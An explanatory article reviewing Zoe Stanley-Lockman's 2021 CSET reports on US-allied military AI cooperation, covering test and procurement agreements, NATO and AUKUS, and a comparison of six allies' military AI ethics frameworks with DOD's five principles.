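# Zoe Stanley-Lockman's CSET reports on military AI cooperation among US allies

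## The author, the two reports and their setting

In August 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, published two reports by the defense analyst Zoe Stanley-Lockman on how the United States and its allies could cooperate on military artificial intelligence (AI). *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (the Toolbox) argues that the US Department of Defense (DOD) could do much of this work through its existing agreements, exchange programs and forums. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (the ethics report) compares how six allies were approaching the ethics of military AI and examines how well their views fit with American ones. Both reports start from the premise that allies are an advantage DOD should protect as armed forces adopt AI, because the United States acts in coalitions while China and Russia often act alone.

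Stanley-Lockman came to the subject from the study of defense industries. She had been an associate analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies, where, according to EUISS, she worked on defense-industrial issues, arms exports and the development of military capabilities. She then became an associate research fellow in the military transformations program at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. An undated profile from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, PRIO's *Zoe Stanley-Lockman*, lists defense innovation and emerging technologies among her interests and mentions earlier work with the US government on export controls. She and three others wrote *NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020), a NATO Defense College study of how the alliance could organize itself for AI. By June 2022, she was working in the Innovation Unit of NATO's Emerging Security Challenges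 Division (NATO, 2022). She had thus joined one of the two bodies she had singled out in the ethics report as the best places for allies to align their views.

Stanley-Lockman writes both reports mainly for DOD. In the Toolbox, she examines how the department can use its existing arrangements for science and technology cooperation for AI, and concludes that most of their usefulness is untapped. She sorts them into three groups: formal agreements, the network of research offices and exchange posts that US forces keep abroad, and multilateral bodies such as NATO. Her definition of cooperation includes aligning policy, testing, joint research, lending staff, sharing data and setting standards, as well as building or buying equipment together. The attraction of existing arrangements is that officials could begin quickly, without long negotiations or a pooled budget, and early successes would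 build goodwill for harder projects later. She does not claim that these are the best routes or the only ones, and she expects the sensitivity of military data to remain a core obstacle to the most advanced kinds of cooperation.

The ethics report starts instead from DOD's wish to lead other countries on AI ethics. DOD was then the only defense ministry to have adopted ethical principles for AI, and Stanley-Lockman argues that it first needs to know what those countries think. She looks at France, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, and finds that they mostly agree with the United States and with each other that existing law applies to AI, that humans stay responsible for decisions, and that developers should look for ethical risks at the design stage. The differences are fewer and lie mainly in how far allies apply civilian rules on accountability and trust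 to defense. She still wants DOD to watch them, because allies that judge the risks differently may refuse to authorize operations alongside one another. She is inconsistent about how serious this is. Her claim in the summary that the differences "could" become liabilities is much easier to defend than her claim in the introduction that a failure to align views "will inevitably undermine" the ability of allied forces to work together.

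The Toolbox lists channels for cooperation, and the ethics report examines whether allies agree enough to use them. The reports differ slightly on whether cooperation or agreement on values has to come first. In the Toolbox, Stanley-Lockman expects joint research on shared priorities to create the goodwill for agreement on values. In the ethics report, she observes that many allies want a firm approach to ethical risk before they invest in AI capabilities at all. General André Lanata, then NATO's commander for transformation, disliked that order and wrote in the foreword to the study by Gilli and colleagues that ethical reflection was essential but "must not slow us down" in exploring the technology. Stanley-Lockman's two positions can both hold if they apply to different activities. Two countries need not settle their rules of engagement before their laboratories study how to train a model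 on data that neither side reveals, but they must do so before their armies act on the same model's output in an operation.

### US policy up to August 2021

Both reports build on earlier US defense policy, most of it only three years old at the time. DOD's 2018 AI strategy included a role for international partners. The National Defense Strategy of the same year described US alliances as an "asymmetric strategic advantage" that no rival could match, and Stanley-Lockman bases her case on that idea. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was in charge of spreading AI through the department and also ran the international side. Its aims abroad were to shape norms around democratic values, make sure that allies' data could work together, and build channels for transferring technology securely. In 2020 the JAIC set up the AI Partnership for Defense, an informal forum that had grown to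 16 countries, including the United States, when Stanley-Lockman wrote. In 2022 DOD folded the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, so recommendations in both reports that name the JAIC now fall to that office.

In the defense authorization act for 2021, Congress also directed the government to support cooperation with strategic allies on research, assessment and resources for trustworthy AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress had created to advise it and the president, delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission proposed a "coalition of coalitions" for technology cooperation and wanted the United States to build joint test beds with allies, meaning shared facilities for trying out AI systems. Stanley-Lockman thinks these test beds may be the best technical choice but doubts that governments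 will quickly find the money and coordination for them, which is one reason she turns to what already exists. Cooperation was official policy by the time she wrote, but she found that it had not been linked to particular instruments officials could use.

### The five principles and "responsible AI"

The ethical side of US policy began with the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of outside advisers to DOD. In July 2018 the board started a 15-month process of public consultations, expert roundtables, a tabletop exercise and a classified session in which participants challenged the draft ideas. Officials from close partner nations took part in some of the consultations, including the monthly meetings of an informal working group. The board recommended five principles in October 2019, and DOD adopted them with small changes in February 2020. Stanley-Lockman quotes them in full.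 The principles are easiest to follow through one imagined case, such as a program that picks out military trucks in drone footage for an intelligence analyst.

The first principle is that AI use must be *responsible*. DOD personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for developing, deploying and using the system. If the program labels a school bus as a troop carrier and the analyst passes the label on unchecked, the fault lies with people in the chain, not the software. In its supporting document, the board had divided this responsibility into three layers: those who design, buy and test a system, those who make decisions with it during hostilities, and the accountability mechanisms that apply afterwards.

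*Equitable* means that the department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. For example, if developers trained the program mostly on footage from one region, it might mistake farm vehicles elsewhere for military ones. The developers would have to look for such errors and try to correct them. DOD commits to making this effort but doesn't specify how much bias may remain.

An AI capability is *traceable* if the relevant staff adequately understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and design documents. After the school bus error, an investigator should be able to find out which version of the program was running, what footage it was trained on, and who labeled that footage.

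The *reliable* principle requires a system to have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A program that passed its tests on daytime desert footage, for example, is not cleared for use in snow at night. This principle depends most directly on the testing work in the Toolbox.

*Governable*, the last of the five, requires that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves. If a camera upgrade makes the program flag every vehicle on the road, its operators should notice and be able to shut it down.

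The principles are short, and words such as "appropriate" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. By 2021 DOD had moved on to applying them, under the name *responsible AI*. The name is confusing because "responsible" is also the first of the five principles. DOD uses "responsible AI" to cover all five, together with the governance, testing, acquisition rules and training that put them into practice. By then the JAIC had run a pilot course to teach staff from different professions about AI ethics, and its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had presented the principles as a way to open dialogue abroad and advance interoperability.

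On May 26, 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum. She set up a working council of senior officials and ordered a department-wide strategy and implementation pathway, a workforce development plan, and recommendations on acquisition. She organized the effort around six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI "ecosystem", and the workforce. Stanley-Lockman points out that only the ecosystem tenet explicitly mentions international engagement. She also notes that Hicks asked the council to report on supply chain risks, which the board had barely considered. On this point the United States was catching up with France, which had worried about dependence on foreign suppliers from the beginning.

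Officials were still drafting the strategy that Hicks had ordered when the ethics report came out, so Stanley-Lockman was writing for people who could still change it. She suggests that they incorporate allies' broader ideas of responsibility into the strategy, including norms on arms control and on the spread of military AI.

### Interoperability and testing

Both reports rely mainly on two technical ideas. The first is interoperability, which Stanley-Lockman summarizes as forces being able to operate together because they can understand each other. Her formal definition, taken from a RAND study of coalition air operations, is the ability of systems, units or forces to provide services to others, accept services from them, and use what they exchange to operate effectively together. NATO doctrine divides interoperability into three dimensions. The technical dimension covers hardware and systems,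 such as whether a Dutch command post can read the output of an American truck-spotting program. The procedural dimension covers doctrine and procedures, such as whether Dutch rules allow a commander to act on a machine's label that no human has checked. The human dimension covers language, terminology and training. For example, an American analyst and a Dutch one may both see "high confidence" on the screen but have learned to interpret it differently.

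The example shows why a seemingly technical matter also involves ethics. A cable or a common file format solves only the first problem. Stanley-Lockman warns that if countries build AI decision aids on different doctrinal, legal and policy assumptions, a coalition may field systems that some of its members cannot use. She adds that allies spend less than DOD on digitalizing their forces, and that the gap in capabilities keeps growing. The harm would be political as well as tactical, since governments that cannot rely on each other's systems may come to trust each other less.

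The other idea is TEVV, or testing, evaluation, validation and verification. In ordinary engineering usage, testers run a system and record what it does, and evaluators judge the results. Verification checks that developers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what users need in its intended setting. Stanley-Lockman gives several reasons why DOD's TEVV methods will not carry over to some kinds of AI, especially deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. A validation result holds only for the context of the test and is little guide to new or unknown surroundings. Opponents can craft inputs that fool a model, so testing must also cover security. A system that keeps learning in service may also pick up behavior that its original certificate did not cover, though this does not apply to a model that developers freeze before release.

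She thinks allies can help most with testing, and calls TEVV an important but underrepresented part of military AI cooperation. If a system behaves predictably at an unfamiliar foreign test site, that is stronger evidence that it is reliable than passing tests only at home, and it gives the ally who watched a reason to trust the system. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a guide to recommended practices for US national security departments published the same month, also identifies areas where work with allies would benefit interoperability and trust. It goes further by suggesting that the same practices could inform future discussions of military AI with strategic competitors.

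### The limits of the comparison

Stanley-Lockman is open about what she left out, and some of the omissions affect how much readers can rely on the ethics report. She used only public documents, so her ranking of allies' views as "articulated", "emerging" or "nascent" reflects what they had published. A ministry with detailed but secret internal rules would rank at the bottom. She calls the scale subjective and flexible. Even the best-documented positions, those of France and Australia, were not necessarily official policy.

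She also excluded autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. She covers mission support software, some command and control systems, cyber detection, office and logistics applications, and intelligence tools. This choice made sense because diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013 and a large literature existed, while other kinds of military AI got little attention. DOD also had a separate directive on autonomy in weapons, dating from 2012, so the division was natural from an American point of view, but many allies treated the two subjects as one. She therefore sometimes has to infer a country's views on other military AI from what it had written about autonomous weapons or about the medical and technical enhancement of soldiers.

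The ethics comparison omits Japan and South Korea because neither had issued public views. Their absence matters because both reports cite competition with China as a main reason for cooperating, yet Australia is the only one of the six allies in the ethics report that lies in the Indo-Pacific. In the Toolbox, Stanley-Lockman finds that DOD's agreements also lean heavily toward Europe, with few openings for joint testing with Indo-Pacific allies. Japan and South Korea belonged to the AI Partnership for Defense, and she names that forum as a place where DOD could engage them on norms before they had published anything of their own.

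## Using existing defense agreements for AI cooperation

In 2021 the United States already had agreements that let allies test equipment on American ranges, exchange research data and send scientists to US laboratories. Most of them predated the current interest in AI. Stanley-Lockman relies mainly on the formal agreements because they let governments exchange data and pay for each other's services. In her scheme, the armed services' research offices and exchange programs provide contacts and people, and multilateral bodies such as NATO provide common rules.

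### Test and evaluation agreements

In 2021 the United States had bilateral test and evaluation agreements with nine European countries, Canada and Australia, and a joint one with the other Five Eyes members. Under these agreements, the parties sign smaller arrangements for particular projects. One type, for the "reciprocal use of test facilities", lets a country use a foreign range and pay the host for each test without setting up a shared budget. Stanley-Lockman notes that no other kind of international agreement offers this. An arrangement can also cover multiple test periods over several years, which suits AI because developers keep updating their models. The agreements also let DOD post staff to foreign test sites.

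A foreign test range is useful because it is new to the system. Nurkin and Konaev (2022) explain in *Eye to eye in AI* that AI systems often do well in stable settings but struggle when their inputs change. A model trained to recognize vehicles at home may have also learned features of the local ground, and a test at home would not expose the mistake. If the model also works abroad, it is less likely to be relying on those features, though one success proves little about how it would perform in other places.

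Stanley-Lockman also wants allies to use the agreements for threat modelling, or working out in advance how an enemy might attack a system. One threat she discusses is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data before testing begins, so testers may never notice. Another is an adversarial attack, which alters an input in a way people cannot see but that makes the model misclassify it. Allies could record their test results in a common structure, find out which attacks and failures occur most often, and test for those first. Later they could use the records to train software that detects suspicious behavior in other AI systems.

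A related program, Foreign Comparative Testing, funds DOD tests of allied products that the department might buy. By Stanley-Lockman's count, 280 of its projects over 40 years led to purchases. The program was still running in August 2025, and according to a briefing from that month, officials deal directly with companies and need no international arrangement (U.S. Department of Defense, 2025). This makes the program a simple way for DOD to evaluate finished allied products, but it does little to help allies evaluate American ones.

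### Reciprocal procurement memoranda

Reciprocal procurement memoranda are mainly trade agreements in which each government waives its "buy national" rules for the other's defense companies. In the US, the waiver spares partner countries' companies a 50 percent surcharge that DOD otherwise adds to low foreign bids when comparing offers, according to *International Trade* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Stanley-Lockman lists 26 partners and leaves out Australia, although she mentions an Australian memorandum in an endnote as the only one that does not cover research. GAO counts 28 partners, adding Australia as well as Lithuania, which signed in 2021.

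Stanley-Lockman focuses more on the clauses on research and data than on the trade provisions. Two governments can add a data exchange annex, which specifies the technical information they may share and can include classified research. As a precedent, she cites an annex between the United States and Israel that covered "software development methodologies", technology forecasting and the testing of new technologies. She dates the annex to 1970, but the document she cites is from April 1988. She concludes from this example that allies could first agree on how their teams write and update software, and leave the harder question of sharing sensor data for later.

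The memoranda could also support joint research on ways to train AI without sharing the data. In federated learning, each country trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only its changes to the model. A coordinator combines the changes and returns the improved model for another round. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it. Allies could also train models on synthetic data, which has the same structure as real sensor data but does not reveal the real data's characteristics.

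These methods were immature and expensive in 2021. Stanley-Lockman puts the computing cost of federated learning at about ten times that of training on data in one place. Her source is a 2020 podcast interview, so the figure is best read as a rough guide. She concludes that federated learning makes sense for a few narrow projects, and that its cost could cancel out the savings from working together.

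Data ownership is the harder problem, because most US defense contracts leave data rights with the contractor. The memoranda commit governments only to seek agreement with their industries about transferring the data, so two defense ministries could sign an annex and still be unable to exchange the footage they want.

The remaining uses are more modest. The memoranda require senior armaments officials to meet regularly, and the officials could use these meetings to compare how they buy AI. Allies could use other annexes on quality assurance to agree on benchmarks and audit trails while there are no formal AI standards. South Korea had only a separate, narrower quality assurance agreement.

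### Bilateral projects, research offices and exchanges

A few projects already dealt with AI directly. In June 2019 the JAIC agreed to work with Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency on AI for humanitarian assistance and disaster relief, a relatively uncontroversial subject. Stanley-Lockman sees the project as a possible model for other partners in the region, but adds in an endnote that disaster relief tools are hard to separate from other surveillance uses. Software that finds flooded roads in aerial images, for instance, could also help an army plan a route. DOD was also funding academic research with Britain on how people and AI systems make decisions together, with up to $3 million from the United States and £1.5 million from Britain.

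The US Army, Navy and Air Force also keep research offices abroad, including in Britain, Japan and Chile. Their staff visit laboratories, award small grants and look for useful technology. They can work with countries that have no formal testing or procurement agreement with DOD. The Navy, for example, supported research on machine learning methods with Vietnam and Malaysia. But the offices have no shared database or directory of their work. A researcher in one service may not know whom to ask in another, and two offices can pay for the same research without knowing it. The staff are not official government representatives, so they cannot negotiate policy.

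Exchange programs send people abroad for longer periods. The Air Force's program for engineers and scientists had 16 partner countries in 2021, and agreements with India and Taiwan were in preparation. Stanley-Lockman found no other tool that explicitly provided for military science exchanges with either. The program does not permit transfers of technical data, so a visiting engineer can learn how a laboratory works but cannot take its datasets home. Less formal postings, such as that of a Dutch officer at the JAIC, can also deal with policy. Allies with few AI specialists may not want to lend them, so she expects short assignments to be more popular.

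### NATO, the Five Eyes and the AI Partnership for Defense

NATO's particular strength is setting military standards. Its standards already covered image formats, data storage and data links, which AI systems need to exchange information. Stanley-Lockman recommends that the alliance leave general AI standards to civilian bodies and concentrate on questions that only armed forces have, such as how robust a system must be for a given operation. A NATO standard might require developers to document the lighting conditions in their training images, so that a commander knows whether the software was trained on images taken at dusk. NATO has since adopted principles of responsible use for AI, but engineers still need thresholds and test procedures to apply them. Progress may be slow because all members must agree on a standard and then each must implement it at home, which she says is the harder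 step.

The Five Eyes countries trust each other more and already share intelligence, so they can try more sensitive projects. In November 2018, Australia hosted the Autonomous Warrior exercise, where more than 100 engineers worked on and tested a shared command system. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States had each contributed software. The command system was meant to let one operator control 17 different uncrewed systems. Stanley-Lockman values the trial because the partners both built the software and tested it in a military exercise. The trial is a good precedent for joint work, but she reports the software's goal without giving figures on how well one person managed all 17 systems.

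The AI Partnership for Defense is open to more countries because it involves no negotiated treaty. It began with 13 members in September 2020, and Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had joined by the following summer. Its first two meetings focused on responsible AI, and the third also covered the workforce. Officials could use the group to compare policies, but it gave them no right to use a test range or receive a dataset. Stanley-Lockman thought it was too early to judge what the group could do for research or testing.

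### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how the tools would be used together. Suppose Norway has trained an image classifier to find military trucks in drone footage, mostly of snow and forest. To find out whether it works in the desert, Norway asks to use an American test range.

Norway gets access through the bilateral test agreement by signing an arrangement for the reciprocal use of test facilities and paying for the range time. The agreement also allows the two countries to exchange the results and provides a way to post staff at the test site. An existing NATO image format lets the Norwegian program read the footage.

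The program found 94 of every 100 trucks at home but finds only 71 in the desert. The engineers discover that it had relied partly on the dark tracks that trucks leave in snow. To retrain it, Norway asks for American desert footage. Sharing the footage requires a data exchange annex under the procurement memorandum and, if a contractor owns it, the contractor's consent. If the Americans refuse, the two sides could try federated learning at a higher cost. They must also decide whether 71 is good enough, because an image format doesn't specify how reliable a classifier has to be. They would have to write their own threshold into the project until NATO agreed on one.

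The plan would have failed at the first step in 2021 if Japan had taken Norway's place, because Japan had a procurement memorandum with the United States but no test agreement. South Korea had neither a procurement memorandum nor a test agreement with the United States.

### Are the existing tools enough for a start?

Existing defense agreements mostly allow AI cooperation with European allies, at least legally. In August 2021, Stanley-Lockman described a joint test agreement with France, Germany, Italy and Britain as still under negotiation, but it had been in effect since January 20. DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program*, the fiscal year 2021 account by DOD's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, gives that date and also supports her claim about speed. An arrangement for German troops to test their defenses against chemical and similar weapons took effect on June 16,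 2021, and the tests in Utah began twelve days later. Those dates leave out the time officials spent preparing the arrangement, but they show that testing can begin soon after an arrangement is signed.

The existing tools were not enough in the Indo-Pacific, where only Australia and New Zealand had access to the test agreements. Stanley-Lockman concludes that the region may need more structured arrangements in the longer term. New negotiations have since narrowed the gap. The fiscal year 2024 edition of DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)* lists a test agreement with Japan that took effect in March 2024 and runs until 2049. According to GAO, DOD was also in preliminary discussions about procurement agreements with South Korea and India in November 2024. Stanley-Lockman's advice to start with existing agreements was sound for Europe, but for Japan it could only be a temporary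 measure until a new agreement was negotiated.

Secrecy is a problem under any of these agreements. In the invented example, both Norway and the United States learned that Norway's classifier fails in the desert. Stanley-Lockman admits that allies may hesitate to share test data that reveals weaknesses, and suggests that they decide beforehand which parts of testing they will share data from. This would help them start sharing, but they will probably choose the least sensitive results, and a partner who sees only those has less reason to trust the system in combat.

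Konaev and Chahal (2021), in *The Path of Least Resistance*, propose starting with logistics and maintenance, where mistakes usually have milder consequences. Much of this work takes place away from combat, in settings similar to those of a civilian company. Forces could adapt commercial software, for example to predict when a truck needs a new part, and testers can check such predictions against clear measures. Cooperation on maintenance is also less likely to provoke public opposition than cooperation on armed drones. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were already pursuing AI for logistics. Konaev and Chahal suggest that allies agree on common rules for pooling nonsensitive data, do joint research, work with companies across borders, and test the results in military exercises.

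This is the most practical answer to the secrecy problem, and it would give Japan and South Korea a project both already had reasons to want, but it doesn't remove the problem. Konaev and Chahal stress that logistics determines how long a force can keep fighting, so an enemy could learn from a complete maintenance record which units cannot move. Allies could start with ordinary trucks before moving on to missile batteries. They would still have to deal with contractors' ownership of data and with privacy laws that differ from country to country. Uncertainty about the research exemptions in European data protection law had already stalled some work between the US National Institutes of Health and European partners.

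### What has happened since 2021

DOD has kept using its test agreements, but rarely for anything it describes as AI. In its account for fiscal year 2020, DOT&E named autonomous systems as a technology the United States might test abroad. It listed 33 arrangements in effect in fiscal year 2024. Three of them, two with Germany and one with Italy, covered test instruments, procedures and data for autonomous vehicles. None of the 33 descriptions mentions AI. Typical subjects were protective clothing, rifles, electronic warfare and the F-35 fighter. Some of the larger projects may include AI software that the short descriptions leave out, but there is little sign that officials took up Stanley-Lockman's idea of AI testing as a regular service between allies.

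Starting new projects has also become harder. GAO's *International Agreements* (August 2026) examined 303 arrangements that the armed services had made with foreign partners from fiscal year 2021 through 2025, including those for test facilities. The yearly number fell from a peak of 73 in 2022 to 58 in 2025, and the annual value fell by 87 percent between 2021 and 2025. For AI testing, delays matter more than the drop in value, because a few very large equipment projects can dominate the total value. Reviews at the top of the department typically took 3 to 15 months, and some arrangements took years. The Air Force had at least 24 waiting for approval, some since 2023. Officials blamed staff shortages and a hiring freeze, among other causes. In January 2025, the department paused some arrangements for at least six months to check them against the new administration's priorities.

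The rules on cost sharing also became stricter. Until fiscal year 2023, DOD accepted projects in which partners paid different but fair shares. Its lawyers then began to advise that the shares must be equal unless the defense secretary or a delegate approved an exception. GAO found that some partners withdrew because they could not afford this. The lawyers based their advice on an amendment in the 2021 defense authorization act, in which Congress also called for more AI cooperation with allies. The change may affect joint research with smaller allies more than pay-per-use testing, in which the visitor buys a service and does not share the cost of a project.

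Australia, Britain and the United States created a new channel for cooperation when they announced the AUKUS security partnership in September 2021, one month after Stanley-Lockman published the Toolbox. Its technology program includes AI and autonomy. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while drones were in flight, which is close to the cooperation Stanley-Lockman had in mind. AUKUS also covers export controls, which the procurement memoranda do not. Under a US rule that took effect on December 30, 2025, approved users in the three countries need no American export license for certain defense goods and services, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*. The rule excludes a list of technologies, so its value for a particular AI system depends on what is on the list. The three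 countries already had the closest access to each other's ranges and data, so AUKUS has mostly deepened existing cooperation rather than extending it to new countries.

NATO had only announced its innovation accelerator when Stanley-Lockman was writing. The accelerator opened its first competitions in 2023 and gives companies grants and access to test centers in member countries. This helps start-ups with promising sensors or software, but it does not give one defense ministry access to another's military data.

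Congress has created an assistant secretary position for international armaments cooperation, which will bring oversight of these arrangements into one office. DOD also accepted GAO's recommendations to communicate rule changes promptly and manage problems more systematically. DOT&E, the department's test office, promised in its *2025 Annual Report* to overhaul the department's test policy and manuals, and officials could use that overhaul to add allied testing of AI to the rules. They will also need people to do the testing, and DOT&E lists AI among the fields in which the department must still recruit, train and keep test staff.

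## How the allies' ethics frameworks compare

Before allies can judge each other's test results, they need to know which risks the others consider acceptable. In the ethics report, Stanley-Lockman sorts six allies by how much they had published on this question by August 2021. She calls the views of France and Australia "articulated", those of Britain and Canada "emerging", and those of the Netherlands and Germany "nascent". For the lowest group, she also considers how easily she could compare a country's views with the American position. This counts against Germany, where officials had worked more on arms control than on principles for their own forces.

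### France: "controlled AI"

France was the first European ally to publish a military AI strategy, in September 2019, five months before DOD adopted its principles. The ministry's guiding idea was *IA maîtrisée*, officially translated as "controlled AI". *Maîtrisée* means mastered or harnessed, so the phrase does not necessarily refer to a human operating the system. France separately committed to keeping commanders responsible for the use of weapons, and it did not plan to build fully autonomous systems that escape human control.

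The ministry wanted to match the amount of testing to the importance of the task. During design, a team would decide which of a system's functions are most critical, then set the level of safety, security and explainability each function must reach. Software that warns a pilot of a missile would need much more evidence to pass than software that predicts when a truck needs a new filter. Stanley-Lockman finds a gap in this plan because the ministry hardly discussed how to validate a system that meets conditions its testers never tried, or one that changes after it enters service. The ministry hoped that future standards and certification schemes would help.

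The French approach differs most from the American one on sovereignty. In its *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019), the French defense ministry (ministère des Armées) observed that American and Chinese companies dominated AI, and that mostly American ones ran the cloud computing behind it. Anyone can obtain the general algorithms, but companies guard their settings and training data. The ministry therefore wanted to be able to audit and modify the algorithms and data in weapons and other critical systems. Stanley-Lockman notes that a foreign system could count as "uncontrolled" if its supplier had no right to hand over the data. An American product might fail this requirement even if it passed every performance test. The ministry also wanted its systems to work with those of allies, which is harder if it turns down the products they use.

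By 2021 France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, had issued opinions on soldier enhancement and autonomous weapons, but not on AI in general. Stanley-Lockman inferred from those opinions that France would consider it irresponsible to rely too heavily on AI. The committee has since confirmed this in its *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, written after the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. One of its 12 recommendations is that soldiers keep learning basic skills so that they can fight without AI. The committee also wants commanders to be able to vary how much a system does automatically, and wants clear responsibilities for everyone involved, including programmers and the people who label data. It opposes banning any line of research in advance, because French forces may need to understand a weapon that they could not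 ethically use.

The committee still wants the forces to train and test models on data they control, and accepts that this will cost money. It also wants France to preserve interoperability with allies as far as possible. The committee's opinions are only advisory, but the ministry has acted on sovereignty. It created its own defense AI agency in May 2024. That agency manages a three-year framework deal with the French company Mistral AI, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. In June 2026 the government declared defense AI an essential security interest of the nation, according to the ministère des Armées et des Anciens combattants' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

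### Australia: forms for contractors to fill in

Australia's main text was *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2020), a technical report by the defense department's research organization. It came out of a single workshop with people from the armed forces, industry, universities and civil society, and it was not government policy, although the department was already trying out its tools. The Method has five "facets", each with a question attached:

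- *Responsibility*: who is responsible for the AI?
- *Governance*: how do people control it?
- *Trust*: what would justify trusting it?
- *Law*: how can forces use it lawfully?
- *Traceability*: how do they record what it does?

The facets were meant as questions for developers to work through, with tools for doing so, and not as principles for the department to adopt.

Suppose a company is building a program that suggests supply routes to a commander. The company first completes a checklist describing the military setting, the decisions the program supports, how operators will work with it, and how someone might misuse it. The checklist also names the outside experts and test methods the company will use. Next, the company fills in a risk matrix, a spreadsheet that lists, for each activity, the ethical issue, the risk of ignoring it, the planned action, a timeline and the person in charge.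 An official reading the spreadsheet could see, for example, that the company promised to check whether the program sends convoys past hospitals but has not yet done so.

For high-risk projects, the contractor must also write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. Early in the project, the department and the contractor negotiate which safety and human factors plans the system needs. The results can inform the legal review of new weapons required by the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Stanley-Lockman considers this link between risk assessment and testing one of the most concrete practices any ally had developed. It also gives companies a commercial motive to find ethical problems early, since one found late can delay or prevent a sale. But contractors largely assess themselves, so the department needs staff who know enough to challenge them.

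The Method also borrows "contestability" from Australia's civilian AI principles, meaning that people significantly affected by an AI system should have a timely way to challenge its use or output. It is easy to imagine an officer challenging software that denied them a promotion, but much harder to imagine civilians near a target challenging a system used there. The Method offers little guidance on what counts as a significant effect. Stanley-Lockman advises the United States to find out whether joint projects with Australia could face such formal challenges.

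She also describes one product, Athena AI, which a small Australian company developed using the Method. The software identifies hospitals and other sites that forces must not attack. The company validated its data and designed the software to alert users when a classification is less certain. It also developed a 70-page legal and ethical framework. Stanley-Lockman gives no error rates, so the case is better evidence that developers can follow the Method than that the software protects hospitals.

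Australian officials and scholars are still working on these questions. In *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas (2026) introduced a podcast in which defense officials discussed how to keep commanders accountable as autonomy changes decision making. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic see a further problem in joint development under AUKUS, because the partners have different legal requirements and assurance standards and must decide who is responsible for a system several countries built.

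### Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany

In 2021 Britain's main public text was the "biscuit book", an introduction to AI from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It posed sensible questions, such as whether a system would "fail gracefully" outside its design limits, but didn't require anyone to answer them. The defense ministry adopted five principles in June 2022: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It later issued a directive, and Liivoja (2025) examines the November 2024 version in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*. The directive requires teams to identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action, and to show that the system's benefits justify any harm. Liivoja notes that this goes well beyond the law of armed conflict, since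 it also covers subtler effects such as soldiers losing skills.

For Canada, Stanley-Lockman relied on a 2017 framework for assessing the ethics of human enhancement, meant to be broad enough for any new technology. It helps officials notice risks, including what adversaries might do with a technology, but contains little advice on reducing them. Canada's defense department also had to follow the government's civilian rules on automated decisions. The department had already run into trouble for failing to protect privacy when it used AI to improve workplace diversity. The ministère de la Défense nationale (2024) has since published an AI strategy that also covers automated decision systems and commits the department to safe, responsible and ethical use.

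The Dutch source was a 2020 study of AI risks in national security by the research organization TNO. It listed dangers such as error and overdependence without explaining how to manage them. Stanley-Lockman expected the Netherlands to develop its views in international forums, and it did. The Netherlands and South Korea led summits on responsible military AI in 2023 and 2024, and about 60 states supported the resulting declarations.

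In Germany, the debate about autonomous weapons had crowded out other military uses of AI, and the foreign ministry was in charge of the subject. The most detailed German text came from Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute, which studied the Future Combat Air System, a planned network of crewed aircraft and drones. Of the eight uses of AI they examined, they judged three to be ethically fairly harmless: cyber security and resilience, operator training, and cutting lifecycle costs. Stanley-Lockman disagrees about cyber security, because an enemy who can tamper with a system makes it unreliable. As a NATO member, Germany has shared the alliance's AI principles since October 2021.

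### How much the allies agree

Stanley-Lockman finds that the allies agree on existing law, human responsibility and an early search for ethical risks. They also agree that AI should serve human needs, and they want technical safeguards throughout a system's life. The table simplifies her comparison with the five DOD principles. She includes no column for Germany. A dash means she found no equivalent, and she warns readers not to interpret this as disagreement.

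| DOD principle | France (2019) | Australia (2020) | Britain (2020) | Canada (2017) | Netherlands (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsible | Responsibility | Policy and risk appetite | Accountability and liability | Exports that strengthen adversaries |
| Equitable | Bias, as part of reliability | Bias, as part of trust | Fair and equitable systems | Equality | – |
| Traceable | Explainability, documentation | Traceability | Explainability | Privacy, confidentiality and security | – |
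| Reliable | Trustworthy | Trust | Trust and assurance | Reliability and trust | Loss of control, errors |
| Governable | Part of "control" | Governance | Resilience | – | System interference |

The allies' frameworks look more alike in Stanley-Lockman's table than in the documents themselves. DOD's "equitable" principle concerns unintended bias in AI, while Canada's "equality" concerns whether enhancing soldiers is fair to others. The British questions under "policy and risk appetite" concern whether the ministry and its partners would want a capability at all, rather than who is responsible for it. In another row, she uses Canada's category of "consent" as an example of feedback from society, although it concerns whether a soldier may refuse an enhancement. She also places Australia's work on bias under trust in the table but under governance in an appendix.

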